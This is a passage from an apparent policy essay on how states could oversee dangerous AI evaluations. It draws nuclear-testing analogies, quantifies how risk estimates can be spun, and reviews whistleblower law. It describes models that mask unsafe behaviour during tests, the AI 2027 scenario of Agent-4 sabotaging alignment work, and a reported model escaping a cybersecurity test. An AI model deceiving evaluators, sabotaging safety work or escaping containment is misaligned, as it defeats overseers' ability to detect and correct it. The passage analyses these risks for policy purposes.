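Many AI failures would also mostly harm other people. A model that gives soldiers bad advice or breaks into a hospital's computers does little personal harm to the leaders of the organization that owns it, so a is low again and hiding the finding can benefit them. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, worry more about unreliable AI in defense and critical infrastructure than about what they consider speculative talk of extinction. If they are right about the danger,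 the older cases are a closer match.

### Evidence that outsiders can't collect

Outsiders can detect nuclear fallout because it crosses borders. A Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, before Moscow had announced an accident, and Hedley Marston found iodine from British bombs in sheep that had grazed far from the explosions. Foreign scientists have no similar way to sample a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, as the GAO did, but not a version that a company or an agency uses only internally. They may learn about that version only when it causes harm elsewhere, as happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

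Even people with access may learn less than they expect. Navaie warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behavior during evaluation, so a pass could be a sign of deception. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, and a test normally catches 80 percent of such flaws. If half of the flawed models detect the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40 percent. A clean result then leaves about a 20 percent chance of a flaw instead of 8 percent. Even if the agency reports honestly, the public is as uncertain as if the test had worked normally and the agency had hidden half the flaws it found.

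Alignment researchers also seldom check one another's claims. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main result. He coded this very small sample alone, and his margin of error allows for the true share of papers citing such a check to be as high as about 28 percent. By contrast, three groups had independently estimated the thyroid doses in Utah by the mid-1960s. Their ranges were wide, but they were estimating the same physical quantity. A minister who calls an alignment result inconclusive will often be right, so it is harder for outsiders to tell when a minister is using the word as an excuse.

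AI staff, however, are better placed to speak out than the AEC's scientists were. Robert Thompsett's animal hospital depended on AEC money when he signed a statement giving up his opinion about the sheep, while an AI researcher can usually find another employer. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

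Companies also keep their own copies of the evidence, so a government that wanted to hide a result would need their cooperation. They might cooperate, because a developer that wants to sell a model has its own reason to keep quiet, and governments are important customers. Classifying AI research, which Mark and Scher examined, would remove much of the difference, because researchers who talked to a newspaper would risk prison, not just their shares or job.

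### A panel puts the risk at 20 percent

Suppose ten allied states appoint nine scientists to judge advanced AI systems. One of the states, the host, wants to train a larger version of its leading system with far more computing power. The scientists put the chance that this leads to loss of control at 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 55 percent. They report the average, 20 percent, and advise the host to stop.

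The host doesn't have to falsify anything to get a lower number.

| Summary of the same nine estimates | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 20% |
| Median | 15% |
| Average without the three highest | 9% |
| Average of the three lowest | 3% |

If V is 10 and H is 100, and the host counts the whole harm as its own, it should stop if the risk is above 10 percent. Leaving out the three highest estimates as outliers brings the estimated risk just below that. The host's spokesman could also truthfully say that four of the nine scientists put the risk at 10 percent or lower.

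The host can also accept the 20 percent and still go ahead. It may say that V is more than 20, or that a rival will cause the same disaster anyway. If the chance of the rival doing so is 15 percent, stopping prevents only 5 points of risk, which is worth 5, less than the 10 the host would give up. The panel has assessed neither V nor the risk from the rival, and the evidence about the rival comes from the host's intelligence agencies.

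Suppose a partner state would lose as much in a disaster but gain only 2 from the larger system. Even if it accepts everything the host says about the rival, it would want to stop if the chance of disaster were above 17 percent, so the panel's figure should be enough. Stopping the host would be worth 5 to the partner in reduced risk, minus the 2 it would forgo, for a net gain of 3. If it would lose 4 in military protection or access to the host's models by quarreling publicly with the host, it will keep quiet even if it agrees with the panel.

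The host's next step would probably be to repair the system and ask for a retest. Suppose the 20 percent risk comes entirely from one fault, and the repair removes that fault half the time. When the repair fails, it still makes the warning signs disappear four times in five. After a clean retest, the chance that the fault remains is 44 percent, and the overall risk is about 9 percent. If the repair works only one time in four, those figures rise to 71 and 14 percent. The host's limit is 10 percent, so the decision depends on how often such repairs work. If nobody has measured that, the host can choose the assumption it prefers.

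*AI 2027* has a similar decision at its center. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to it, as though it had been subtly sabotaging the work. Their memo leaks to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese company is only two months behind.

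The scenario then has two endings. In one the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members' votes decide the outcome. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and its leaders easily convince themselves that they have dealt with the risk. Humanity eventually loses control. After the vote to slow down, the company brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 separately, and the copies contradict one another, so OpenBrain shuts the system down. Its safer replacement is less capable, and the American lead disappears for a time.

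The votes in *AI 2027* fit the prediction that officials will call a finding unproven, and the quick fixes resemble the retest in the panel example. The committee also has the AEC's conflict of interest, because some of its members run the project it oversees. No foreign government has a seat, and America's allies, who have seen only obsolete models, learn about Agent-4 from the press. The committee has no numerical threshold, so the burden of proof is on the researchers worried about Agent-4 instead of on OpenBrain. Under SUBSAFE, the technical authority's objection alone would have kept a submarine in port.

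The scenario is weak evidence for the predictions because it is fiction by people who already worried about misalignment. Its picture of the race is also out of date. AI Futures' follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind it. Officials who feared a foreign rival in the first story would then also face pressure from companies at home.

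### Safeguards and what they cost

Shared access would let other states replicate the tests. As with the official dose estimates discussed earlier, an independent team's endorsement could cut the chance that the host has seriously underestimated the risk from 30 percent to about 8 percent. A second team's endorsement would cut it to under 2 percent, if that team doesn't share the first team's blind spots. But if each foreign team has a 5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the risk of a leak is about 10 percent with two teams and 40 percent with ten. Two teams using different methods would therefore provide most of the benefit.

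The host can reduce the danger by keeping the weights in its own secure building and letting visiting teams run their tests there, though the teams would still learn what the system can do. Hatz describes a study of nuclear cooperation which found that sharing complex safety technology required great trust, since each side risked exposing secrets. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. If a rival is likely to steal the important ideas anyway, letting allies in adds less risk than it seems to.

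Member states should agree on their thresholds, and on how to combine the experts' estimates, before they see any results. If the ten states in the example had chosen a 10 percent limit and a plain average in advance, the host could not have settled on 9 percent afterward. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. They want elected representatives and regulators to set risk thresholds through public deliberation, with nuclear power as the model. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. If loss of control killed everyone within a year, a 20 percent chance of it would be 2,000 times Starr's limit.

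Publishing a threshold does little harm to security, though a rival could use it to guess when the host would have to stop. The test questions can stay secret.

A threshold can also be too hard to meet. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened a predictable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objects that stop orders would expire after 45 days and finds it unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The panel's 20 percent verdict might therefore fail in court.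 A demanding test does protect companies from officials who use safety as a pretext, which is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Recording dissent requires fewer resources, and it would have made the AEC's 1954 announcement about the sheep much harder to write. In the panel example, the record would include all nine estimates and the reasons for them, so anyone with access could see which ones the host had left out. A public list of dissenters' names would help foreign recruiters and vindictive superiors, so the panel could publish only the number of dissenters and keep their names and reasons in a dated, sealed file.

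The duty to announce that a verdict exists should cover favorable and unfavorable verdicts alike. The announcement would give only the system's name and the date. A rival would learn that a review had ended but not its result, while legislators and partner states would know there was a document to request. In the disclosure models, silence protects an agency only as long as outsiders doubt that it has evidence. The current American reviews preserve that doubt, since nobody has to disclose that a review took place. A rival could still guess that the result was bad if the host usually published a summary and then refused to. For secret military systems, which the name alone might reveal, the panel would have to notify a legislative committee in private.

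The remaining safeguard is a protected channel for staff with security clearances, and American law provides only parts of one. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which should include CAISSI's staff. It excludes employees of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, who have separate rules. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law generally protects private employees only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to point to any law that it breaks.

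California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects AI staff only if the danger they report could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and requirements for internal risk reporting, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

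The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress that they reasonably believe a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A company that punished them would have to reinstate them, pay them double their lost wages and compensate them for other damage. It also could not use a contract to make them give up these rights. Restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter people from talking to the government, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment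 to the annual defense bill. The original bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Even if it passed, the bill would do little for an international panel. It protects only "lawful" disclosures, and giving classified results to someone without clearance is usually a crime. It also doesn't list any international body among the permitted recipients. An American evaluator who told the panel that her government was withholding a test result could lose her job and might go to prison.

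Each member state would therefore need a law naming a cleared officer of the panel as a lawful recipient. Every such officer would be another target for spies, and a foreign agent could pose as an investigator to draw secrets out of worried staff. The states could limit these risks by allowing staff to report only that a finding existed, when the evaluators reached it and which system it concerned. The panel could then ask the host for the specific missing result.
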